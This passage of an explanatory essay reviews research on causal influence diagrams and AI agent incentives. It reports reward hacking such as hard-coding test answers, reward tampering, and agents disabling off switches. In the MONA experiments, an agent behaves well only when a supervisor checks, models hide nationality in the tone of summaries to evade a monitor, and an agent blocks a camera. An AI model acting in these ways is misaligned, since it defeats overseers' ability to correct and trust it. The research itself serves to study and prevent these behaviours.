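Even when the procedure works, its labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility, as though the designer's goal were to produce that kind of thermometer.

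The type of node that represents a user's opinions also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose that posts affect clicks only by changing opinions. If the model includes posts, opinions and clicks, opinions are a chance node on which the recommender has an instrumental control incentive. If the model leaves out clicks, opinions become the recommender's utility. If it leaves out posts, opinions become a decision aimed at clicks, because users' opinions would still adapt if different opinions began to bring more clicks.

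These labels are compatible, since each describes the same adaptation using different variables. Christiano's example is a more serious problem, because its list of variables is complete and one set of labels is wrong. Even when labels are compatible, anyone who quotes a diagram as showing a system's goal should also list the variables. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make a similar point about agency itself in *Agency from a causal perspective*. A man whose sprinkler has broken has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Zachary Kenton expects that a change in the level of detail will usually leave unchanged whether a system contains any agent, but not how many agents it contains or which variables are decisions and utilities. He says he has no results on this yet.

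### Objections to the procedure

Carey, commenting on a post by Kenton and colleagues, objects that their procedure starts with variables already divided into ordinary variables and rules. To apply it to a physical system, someone has to decide what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of the policy's effects. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it wants to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objective answers, and concludes that their definition of agents does more to "crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" than to show how to identify them.

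Everitt agrees that the method needs this division, but replies that repetition can supply it. In the paper's example, a program repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout, and its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. If a modeller deletes the first round's choice and payout, an arrow remains from the rule for payouts to the second round's policy. Merging each rule with its copy from the other round then gives the mechanised graph. This works well for software that plays the same game many times, but is less helpful for an ant, because somebody has to decide what counts as another round.

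Everitt answers that reflexes would have evolved differently in another environment, and he attributes the decision behind a reflex to evolution. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewires a heater so it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. Everitt hopes to distinguish these cases from what he calls proper agents, such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

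Another critic of the paper argues that a rule nobody can change or observe directly is a product of the modeller's imagination. The critic also considers it dangerous to assume that rules stay fixed within a round, because people and other reflective agents can change their policy after a single event. Other agents may anticipate such a change, and the diagram would then need an arrow from an ordinary event to a rule.

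Everitt responds that the work's main value is conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". An experiment that researchers could run in principle can still clarify their thinking. This defence is fair for an actor-critic system, because the developers know both training objectives and can work out what each part would learn after a change. If they do not understand how a system is trained, they would have to imagine the results, and the labels would depend on what they already believed about its goals.

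### Whether a trained system pursues its utility

A developer can also label the training objective correctly and still be wrong about what the trained system pursues. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because after training a system often stops learning and receives no rewards. They argue that the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so the fiction predicts its behaviour. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, treating a system as having goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well.

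A commenter objected in 2019 that the claim about training reward is usually false, because the goal inferred from a trained agent's behaviour often differs from the objective used to train it. A co-author agreed that they should probably weaken the claim.

Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and the floor is dry. If the cheese is on the right in 90% of training rounds, a policy of always going right scores 0.9 on average and a policy of going to the cheese scores 1, so training favours going to the cheese. If the cheese is on the right in every round, both policies score 1 and training favours neither. A mouse that has learned to go right will miss the cheese whenever it is on the left after training. The diagram has the same utility node in both cases. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues (2026) relies on the same kind of tie, since an honest system and one that imitates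 its evaluator can both score perfectly in training.

Kenton and colleagues avoid part of this problem by taking the agent to be the training process rather than the finished policy. Most policies learned by reinforcement learning stay fixed after training so, like the thermostat, they do not count as agents under their definition. This choice of agent makes the diagram easier to defend, but developers usually want to know what the finished system will do. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) studies how goal-directed behaviour develops over time in systems with learning agents.

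### Reward as reinforcement

Some researchers reject the idea that reward is a goal. According to an argument that became prominent in 2022, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If developers press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training mostly strengthens its tendencies to notice and collect rubbish. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it, so the robot need not come to value the button. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success without making it their overriding goal.

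The diagram for the cleaning robot in the previous section admits an incentive to tamper with the program that scores the floor only because the utility node is the reward. If the robot has instead learned to pursue a clean floor, the utility node is the state of the floor. Editing the program does not clean the floor, so the test rules out the incentive. But if the program will also guide the robot's future training, changing it could alter how well the robot cleans later. The diagram would then need a path from the program through later training to the floor, and it would again admit an incentive to control the program, though the robot might now gain by protecting the program from changes.

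Evidence from language models does not settle which utility node is right. Models in 2025 often exploited flaws in their tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected answers to programming tests. This suggests that they were not simply pursuing the working program the developers wanted, but it fits both a goal of passing the tests and a goal of obtaining reward. Tampering with the reward itself appears to be much rarer. In an experiment at Anthropic, a model that could modify its own reward function did so in well under 1% of trials. However, language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking reasoning from the start, which the original 2022 argument did not allow for.

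An experimenter could try to separate these goals by offering a system a choice between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. MacDermott and colleagues similarly propose identifying a system's goal by the changes to which it adapts. In their example, a language model that adjusts its answers to the user's politics might be pursuing the user's approval or more reward. Unlike the frozen policies above, a language model can also adapt to changes described in its prompt, so researchers can run some of these experiments without retraining it. A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model may mention reward only as a way of talking about doing well.

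### What training favours

Defenders can reply that a diagram describes what training favours, whatever goal the system ends up with. Everitt and colleagues say they model frameworks to find general patterns that the details of training may obscure. This is a good reply for behaviour that occurs during training. A recommender trained on actual clicks gets more reward for extreme posts than for neutral ones, so training strengthens the habit of showing extreme posts even if the recommender has no representation of clicks or opinions.

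The reply is weaker for behaviour that never occurs in training, such as editing a scoring program that the robot could reach only after deployment. Training can't have rewarded that behaviour, so the prediction depends on how the learned goal extends to new situations.

It is also weaker when the diagram rules an incentive out, which is the result a developer most wants to rely on. When the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks and the predictor properly ignores changes in opinion, each post earns 0.5, so training neither favours nor discourages extreme posts. If the recommender had come to pursue actual clicks, perhaps because it started as a language model that already knew what recommenders are usually for, it would show extreme posts and earn the same reward. Training would work against that goal only if extreme posts earned less, for example if the predictor gave them 0.4.

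## What a correct diagram still leaves out

The graphical tests give correct answers if the modeller has chosen the right variables, drawn the right arrows and labelled the agent and its objective correctly, and if the trained system pursues that objective. Even then, a developer may not learn how strong an incentive is, or whether the system will change something it has no incentive to change.

### The strength of an incentive

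In the earlier example of the recommender rewarded for actual clicks, an extreme post shifts a user's opinions with probability 0.6, which raises expected clicks by 0.18. If that probability were 0.001, the gain would be 0.0003, but the diagram and the result of the test would be the same.

| Probability that an extreme post shifts opinions | Click probability after a shift | Gain in expected clicks | Opinions shifted per million users |
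|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 600,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0003 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.5005 | 0.0003 | 600,000 |

An exactly optimal recommender shows the extreme post in all three cases because it takes any gain, however small, but a recommender that learns by trial and error may not. It would have to show each post about 60 times in the first case, and about 22 million times in the other two, before the difference in click rates reached twice its standard error. A recommender on a small website would probably never learn to prefer extreme posts from such a small difference, but one on a large platform could.

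The recommender gains equally little in the second and third cases, but it changes 600 times as many opinions in the third. A developer needs to know the gain to predict whether training will produce manipulation, and the number of people affected to estimate how much harm it would do. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

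The arrows also can't show whether manipulation is the reason for a decision. Suppose that an extreme post changes a user's opinions once in a thousand times, and that users click on it with probability 0.8 if their opinions change and 0.6 if they don't. The extreme post then brings 0.6002 expected clicks, compared with 0.5 for a neutral one. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because changing them adds 0.0002 expected clicks, but it would show the same post if opinions never changed.

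Carey defines a form of intent that separates this case from the original one. Under this definition, a recommender intends to influence a variable if its best policy would lose its whole advantage over an alternative without that influence. In the original example, the recommender intends to influence opinions, because expected clicks would fall from 0.68 to 0.5. Here they would fall only to 0.6, so it does not. But Carey proves that the best possible graphical test for intent is the same as the one for instrumental control, so a developer needs the numbers to tell the two cases apart.

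### Christiano's concerns and Carey's replies

Two years after his objection about actor-critic systems, Christiano raised three broader concerns about this research in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021. He called his answers half-baked. He also thought it was valuable for researchers to think formally about incentives, and a good idea to apply this kind of analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems. Carey replied that he basically agreed on the facts but took a more favourable view of what they meant for the research.

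One concern is that most systems people want to deploy will have problematic control incentives, so testing for them will not help much in choosing between designs. For example, a tutoring system rewarded for exam marks has to change what its pupils know. Its diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on their knowledge, which is the point of the system, and also one on their anxiety if anxiety affects marks. A developer who rejected every design with such an incentive could not build the tutor.

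Carey agreed that removing control incentives on all variables is infeasible. His more modest goal was to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and either show how to remove the incentive or prove that removing it is impossible under realistic assumptions. An impossibility proof would also be useful because it could justify putting more resources into other approaches.

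Removing a system's incentive to control its shutdown instruction solves only part of the shutdown problem. Under a method called utility indifference, the system receives a compensating reward if someone tells it to shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing the instruction. Carey's thesis reports that this removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction. But the system still has no reason to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid creating other systems that resist shutdown. A later method, causal indifference, fixes both problems but gives the system no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

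Christiano's next concern was that most systems will have some bad incentives, so developers need to know in much more detail what those incentives are and how their systems respond to them. He was less sure that developers would need a general framework once they had that knowledge. Carey agreed about the need for detail and said he and his colleagues had discussed more specific quantities, such as whether a particular decision causes a particular outcome.

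In a chatbot example from Carey's thesis, half of the users enjoy talking to the chatbot and half do not. A user gains 1 if the chatbot keeps running and they enjoy it, loses 1 if it keeps running and they don't, and gets 0 if it shuts down. If the chatbot does not manipulate users and always does as they ask, their expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If it always does the opposite, their expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. Both chatbots respond to the request, so a developer who knows that a system has a response incentive on its shutdown button still does not know whether it will obey. Carey therefore defines an obedient system as one that is certain to shut down whenever someone asks it to.

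Carey's thesis concedes that developers with abundant experimental data might calculate safety and fairness properties directly and not need the graphical criteria. The formal definitions would still be somewhat useful, because they specify what to calculate, such as the recommender's gain of 0.18.

The third concern was that the analysis misses important incentives, so nobody should use it as an assurance of safety. Christiano's example was a system in which one agent predicts the world and another tries to improve the first agent's predictions about its actions. The system as a whole has an incentive to manipulate the world, but the formalism does not easily capture that incentive. The recommender whose predictor learns from users' past reactions has this structure.

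Carey answered in 2021 that he and his colleagues were extending the analysis to several agents, and that he was pretty confident they would have a good account. His thesis, three years later, still leaves a full analysis to future work, which he expects to rule out some incentives and add others. Treating part of the environment as a rival with its own goals limits how that part can behave, which could rule out some incentives that the single-agent tests allow. A rival that observes an agent's policy and reacts to it could also create incentives that those tests rule out.

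Carey also agreed that an agent may influence a variable that does not contribute to its reward. He and his colleagues had begun to study such side effects but had not decided whether to treat them as less dangerous than instrumental control.

### Influence without an incentive

The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks can shift opinions as a side effect. Suppose its predictor properly ignores changes in opinion, but users find extreme posts more attractive from the start, so the predictor gives 0.6 clicks for an extreme post and 0.5 for a neutral one. The recommender shows the extreme post and shifts the opinions of 60% of users, even though it has no instrumental control incentive on their opinions. In a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Holtman points out that the diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, which he calls "a clear warning" that the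 recommender may affect them.

The concept's original name made this easy to overlook. In 2020, Carey and colleagues called it simply a "control incentive", and a reader could take the absence of one to mean that the agent would leave the variable alone. They did warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy could lead to the same decisions. Armstrong and Gorman's game, in which gameplay knowledge stood in for rankings, was such a case.

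In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who developed the concept of a control incentive agreed that an agent may still influence a variable it has no control incentive over, and said they would call the concept an "instrumental control incentive" from then on. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues explain that "instrumental" means the agent controls the variable as a tool for achieving utility, and that the definition leaves out side effects. Holtman had made a similar change in his own work, writing that a redesign "suppresses" an incentive rather than removing it. The new name makes the result harder to misread, but it gives AI developers no way to find the side effects.

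Carey's thesis introduces impact incentives for that purpose, and a 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues includes them. An impact incentive covers influence on a variable whether or not the influence helps the agent. The modeller chooses a baseline policy π′ for comparison, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

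E[δ(X^π, X^π′)] > c

where X^π is the value of X under policy π. In the example above, let the baseline be to show neutral posts, and let the distance be 1 if a user's opinions differ from what they would have been under the baseline and 0 if not. The expected distance is 0.6, so there is an impact incentive on opinions for any threshold below that.

This definition, unlike that of instrumental control, accounts for the size of an effect. If extreme posts shifted opinions with probability 0.001, a threshold of 0.01 would exclude them. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. A company that compared its new recommender with an old one that already showed extreme posts would find an impact of zero.

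The graphical test for an impact incentive ignores the size of the impact and the baseline it is measured against. A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if both X and a utility node are downstream of the decision. This test flags every variable that the test for instrumental control flags, so it is more cautious, but it is also much less informative. An agent's decision nearly always affects its utility, so in practice the test flags any X the agent can affect. It gives the same result for the recommender rewarded for actual clicks and the one rewarded for predicted clicks, so it cannot show what the redesign achieved.

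A developer can limit side effects by penalising them. If the recommender loses 0.2 for each user whose opinions differ from the baseline, an extreme post is worth 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the recommender shows the neutral post, which is worth 0.5. Carey notes that such a penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable being protected, here users' opinions, because that variable now affects the agent's utility. A developer who treated the absence of that incentive as a sign of safety would therefore reject the penalised recommender, which leaves opinions alone, and accept the unpenalised one, which shifts them.

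The penalty's drawback is that it also gives the recommender an incentive to stop opinions from changing for other reasons. Carey considers this appropriate if, for example, political groups are using the platform to radicalise people and the company wants the recommender to counteract them. If users should be free to discover new interests, he prefers an objective that ignores the recommender's effect on opinions and so lets opinions drift.

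### Missing knowledge

Carey's thesis ends by discussing why only a handful of later projects have used incentive concepts in practical experiments. One reason he gives is that the concepts can't measure how strong an incentive is. Another is that they are hard to apply. To make a recommender ignore its effect on opinions, developers need either the system's own causal model of that effect or data on how users' opinions would develop naturally. In 2024 most leading systems did not use causal models, and Carey thought the user data could be expensive to obtain. The redesigned system might also perform worse.

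Carey thinks the graphical tests are most useful when experts know which variables affect which but not by how much. If they know less, they can't draw the diagram, and if they know much more, they don't need it. A company that runs a recommender may be in both positions at once, with precise data on how posts affect clicks but little knowledge of how changed opinions affect clicks. Carey adds that some situations have no fixed causal graph, and that a branching tree of possible events would describe them better.

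Carey's remaining concern is that experiments may not be able to settle comparisons between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, as with the watered lawns. The thesis's three main definitions, of response, instrumental control and impact incentives, all rely on these comparisons. So does one proposed remedy for the recommender, which rewards it for the clicks users would have given if their opinions had not changed. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues that estimates these clicks from gradual changes in users' behaviour, but the method needs further assumptions about how opinions develop.

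Carey suggests measuring impact by comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies instead of each person's opinions. The company could then measure the impact by showing extreme posts to one random group and neutral posts to another. This makes impact measurable by changing its definition. Suppose half of each group ends up supporting a new law and half opposing it. The distributions are identical, so the measured impact is zero. But the extreme posts may have changed nobody's mind, or they may have turned every supporter into an opponent and every opponent into a supporter. Under the original definition, the impact is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the company cannot tell from the experiment which is true.

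## Comparing training setups, and testing the comparisons

Developers often have to choose between two designs, and a diagram too crude to describe either one fully may still show how they differ. The developer draws both designs with the same variables, changes only the arrows that the design choice affects, and compares the test results. Everitt, Carey and colleagues argue in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that different design choices lead to different causal assumptions, which determine the system's incentives.

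### Which errors cancel

Some mistakes do no harm if both diagrams contain them. If a redesign only removes arrows, every directed path in the new diagram was already in the old one, so the redesign can't introduce an instrumental control incentive, whatever other arrows the modeller got wrong. Not knowing the numbers also matters less. In the recommender example, rewarding predicted clicks removes the gain from shifting opinions, however large that gain is, although a developer who doesn't know its size can't tell how much difference the change makes.

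But the recommender redesign also adds an arrow from the model of the user's original opinions to the reward. Suppose the company updates this model after each post and uses the updated version to predict clicks, but both diagrams omit the update. When the reward is actual clicks, the omission is harmless, because the updated model has no effect on whether the user clicks on that post. When the reward is predicted clicks, there is a path the diagram doesn't show, from the post through the updated model to the reward, and the recommender may gain by changing what the model records about the user. The omission therefore undermines only the diagram of the redesign, which gave the more reassuring result.

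A missing variable can have the same effect. In the mobile game, the redesign removed the incentive to change players' rankings but left the route through gameplay knowledge open. Mistakes about the redesign itself never cancel, because they occur in only one of the diagrams. For example, if the developers wrongly think their click predictor doesn't respond to changes in opinion, they will remove an arrow from the diagram even though the influence it represents still exists in the system.

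The guarantee about removing arrows also doesn't cover value of information. Once the university stopped its model from observing applicants' high schools, race could have value of information, which it couldn't before.

### Reward tampering

In reward tampering, an agent gains reward by changing the reward function, the program that computes its reward, instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to compare several remedies, with a small grid world as the example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The developers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both rewards. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards between 1 and −1.

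An ordinary agent maximises the reward given by whatever reward function is in place at each step. In its diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the later reward function to later rewards. The agent's best plan is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to 1 and collect both.

One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is the one from the cleaning-robot example: the agent scores its plans with the reward function it has now. This cuts the arrow from later reward functions to the rewards that the agent is maximising. What the agent then does depends on another arrow, from later reward functions to later actions. Suppose there is just one rock and one diamond. An agent whose planning includes that arrow expects to deliver the diamond if the user corrects it, and an agent whose planning leaves it out expects to deliver the rock in any case:

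| Does the agent's planning include the arrow? | Value of avoiding the user | Value of crossing the user's square | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | −1 | The agent avoids the user and delivers the rock |
| No | 1 | 1 | The agent takes the direct route past the user, who corrects it, and it delivers the diamond |

Both agents score their plans with the same function, which is wrong at the start. Their diagrams differ by one arrow, and that difference determines whether the developers can correct the mistake. But the second agent has no reason to seek correction, and would have delivered the rock if the user had been standing somewhere else. Unlike the first agent, it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

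The other remedies cut different arrows:

| Remedy | What it cuts | Incentive that may remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct learning: the reward is what the user really wants, which the agent has to infer | The arrow from the reward function to the reward | To make the user's feedback more informative | The developers must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants |
| Counterfactual reward function: the agent uses the function it would have had if it had followed a safe policy | The path from the agent's actions to the function that scores them | To learn more about that hypothetical function | The agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy |
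| Belief-based reward: the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world | The direct arrow from observations to the reward | To preserve the agent's predictive model, if it plans for changes to that model | The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly |

The last of these addresses tampering with the reward function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. If the reward depends on the GPS reading, the car can stop there and still get the reward. If it depends on the car's own belief about where it is, triggering the fault gains nothing, because the car knows the reading is wrong. Another remedy for input tampering doesn't cut any arrows. It uses the full history of actions and observations to withhold reward from agents that have tampered, but Everitt and colleagues think this may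 be impractical, because a function that rewards only one policy is harder to write than the policy itself.

An incentive to get better information can also be dangerous. An agent that learns from the user's feedback might interrogate the user by force. In the diagram, this and asking a polite question are both just ways to make feedback more informative.

Everitt and colleagues note that the remedies were initially developed independently of formal causal analysis, and that the diagrams later showed what they had in common. The diagrams also exposed some assumptions. For instance, the results for agents that use their current reward function require that the function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This can fail if other people can inspect the function, because an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues say that such assumptions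 "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling". They already favoured the method, but they identify something specific that it added to designs several years old. They worked out what optimal agents would do in the grid world, and left it to later research to turn the remedies into practical algorithms and test them.

### Four algorithms and an off switch

A supervisor who overrides an agent's dangerous actions needs to know whether the agent will learn to avoid being overridden. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) answered this question for four learning algorithms, first by analysis and then by experiment. All four ran in the same environments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the algorithm.

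Three of the algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they revise the estimate for the action that the agent actually carried out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the speed of learning and γ sets the weight of future rewards. The algorithms differ in the next action, a′, that they plug into the formula:

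- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate.
- Virtual SARSA uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical SARSA uses the action that the agent really takes next, including any override.

The fourth algorithm, evolutionary search, has no such table. It tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt represent the supervisor's rule for overriding actions as a node in their diagrams. In the real environment, this rule affects the agent's current action and its later ones. Evolutionary search accounts for both effects, because both change the total reward. Q-learning and virtual SARSA learn as if neither effect existed, because their formulas don't include the override. Empirical SARSA accounts for overrides to later actions but not to the current one. The diagrams thus show the environment as each algorithm treats it, which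 may differ from the real environment.

In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the task earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent receives a reward of −3.

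| Algorithm | Effects of overrides it accounts for | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | none | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | on later actions | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
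| Evolutionary search | on current and later actions | reality | does the task properly | exploits | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the policy in the table in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning keeps triggering the supervisor's intervention because it assigns the −3 to "abort", the action the agent carried out, so its estimate for exploiting the real task stays at 3. Evolutionary search found the most worrying policy, which behaves well when the supervisor is checking and cheats on the real task. An agent that did the task properly in both cases would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be the best to use, because their agents make the flaw in the task obvious to the supervisor.

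They also used two existing grid worlds, with 15 runs for each algorithm. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and evolutionary search disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions ignores harmful changes, such as the whisky's effect, as well as useful ones, such as the supervisor's intervention. A developer can get the right behaviour in both worlds with Q-learning, but only by modelling the effect of whisky as part of the environment and the off switch as an override.

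These were real predictions, and one of them settled a disagreement about why Q-learning ignores such changes while SARSA adapts to them. Jan Leike and colleagues had already observed this difference and suggested that it arose because SARSA learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about the best policy. But Virtual SARSA also learns about the policy it is following, and it behaved like Q-learning, as the formulas had implied it would.

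Only part of this insight comes from the diagrams. Langlois and Everitt proved the results from the formulas, and the override does not appear in the formula for Q-learning. They could draw only a partial diagram for empirical SARSA, because that algorithm does not solve a single well-defined optimisation problem. The diagrams did provide a way to separate two kinds of evasion. An agent can change its surroundings, for instance by disabling a switch, or it can choose a policy that looks harmless to the supervisor. Empirical SARSA has an incentive to do the first but not the second.

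Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram. The original has an information link from the override rule to the agent's policy, which a reader could take to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts. In their version, the agent observes only the state, and its decision affects the world through a separate node for the action taken after any override.

### Training an agent to ignore one route

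Langlois and Everitt compared existing algorithms. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, started from the diagram and designed a training objective to match it. Developers choose a variable that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as a user's preferences, and delete the arrows that lead to it from the agent's action. They then train the agent to maximise the reward it would get if that variable behaved as it would have after some default action.

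In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The new objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so the short way is worth 0 and the agent takes the long way.

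The agent doesn't protect the person, though. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They consider this response desirable in many cases, because the agent is adapting to something it didn't plan.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the most successful replaced the least successful. Users grew more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. An ordinary recommender could therefore succeed by making its users more predictable. They changed the measure of success so that it ignored changes in preferences, using three assumptions about how preferences would have developed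 otherwise.

Across 100 repetitions, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They did not reduce the growth in users' loyalty, which the researchers had chosen not to protect. Preferences still drifted because users came to like what they saw. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, and accurate recommenders changed them faster by showing the same topics repeatedly.

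Here the diagram came first and determined what the researchers built. It correctly implied that the incentive would disappear and that side effects could remain. It did not imply that drift would fall, because the theorem puts no limit on side effects. It also did not predict the effect of an earlier remedy, which repeatedly moves recommenders to different groups of users. That remedy slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift became larger.

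The experiment could not test the modelling, because the researchers already knew every causal link in the simulation. They note that outside a simulation it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that experiments alone can't measure most of the effects used in the objective. They add that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that influencing it without a motive is unlikely to do harm. Earlier proposals of this kind had left this condition unstated. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but survives being used as a mallet. The simulated users' preferences were not stable, and nobody has a general way to prove that real users' preferences are.

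### Removing the reward for long plans

A later paper with the same lead author tested a comparison on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. They were interested in hacks that need several steps, where an early action prepares the way for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it:

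ordinary training: maximise rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: maximise rᵢ + approvalᵢ

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The approval term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from the current action through later states to later rewards. Later rewards are no longer utility nodes for the current action in MONA's diagram, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on those rewards. The test still allows an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

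In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. After ordinary training, when the problem was to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward rose, but it did poorly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The pattern held in ten runs of each method.

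In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In five runs, models with ordinary training exceeded 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. They had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, these models' performance fell sharply. Models trained with MONA reached about 0.4, and their performance stayed the same when the nationality was changed.

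In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. An optimal policy would have mentioned it openly, but the model with ordinary training still left it out and hid it in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped what it tried. The incentive to use nationality explains why the model passed the information on, but the incentives in that run can't explain why it did so secretly.

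The third experiment gives the clearest evidence that the incentive itself matters. An agent in a grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode after the first box, unless the agent has blocked its view with another box. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so an agent that blocks the camera and delivers both boxes earns at least 1.5, while an agent that leaves the camera unblocked earns less than 1. Agents learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. The MONA agents might never have discovered the trick, so the researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it.

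The missing path can easily return. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a score. They gave each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the decision it made. Approval now depended on an outcome, so there was a path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed nationality to the copy. A developer who labelled the node "approval" in both setups, and drew no arrow into it from the decision, would have missed the difference.

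Farquhar and colleagues also report a prediction that failed. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could earn more if they took turns winning at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce this arrangement, because it rewards models for results across the whole series. The models coordinated in several ways and got higher rewards when they did, but they always went back to competing. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two models over long episodes. The result is consistent with the theorems, which can rule out an incentive but can't show that a system will learn to act on one.

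The diagram in this work mostly illustrates an argument already contained in the two formulas. Later rewards are plainly absent from the second formula, and Farquhar and colleagues call their proof "straightforward given the CID". The experiments test whether an agent without the incentive also lacks the behaviour, which the formula does not establish. In these three settings it did, but Farquhar and colleagues stress that this need not always be so. A short-sighted agent could still stumble on the first part of a hack, or have a tendency to cheat that it acquired elsewhere.

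MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that looks for the expected test cases and returns the expected answers. And it keeps models from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

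### A penalty on written reasoning

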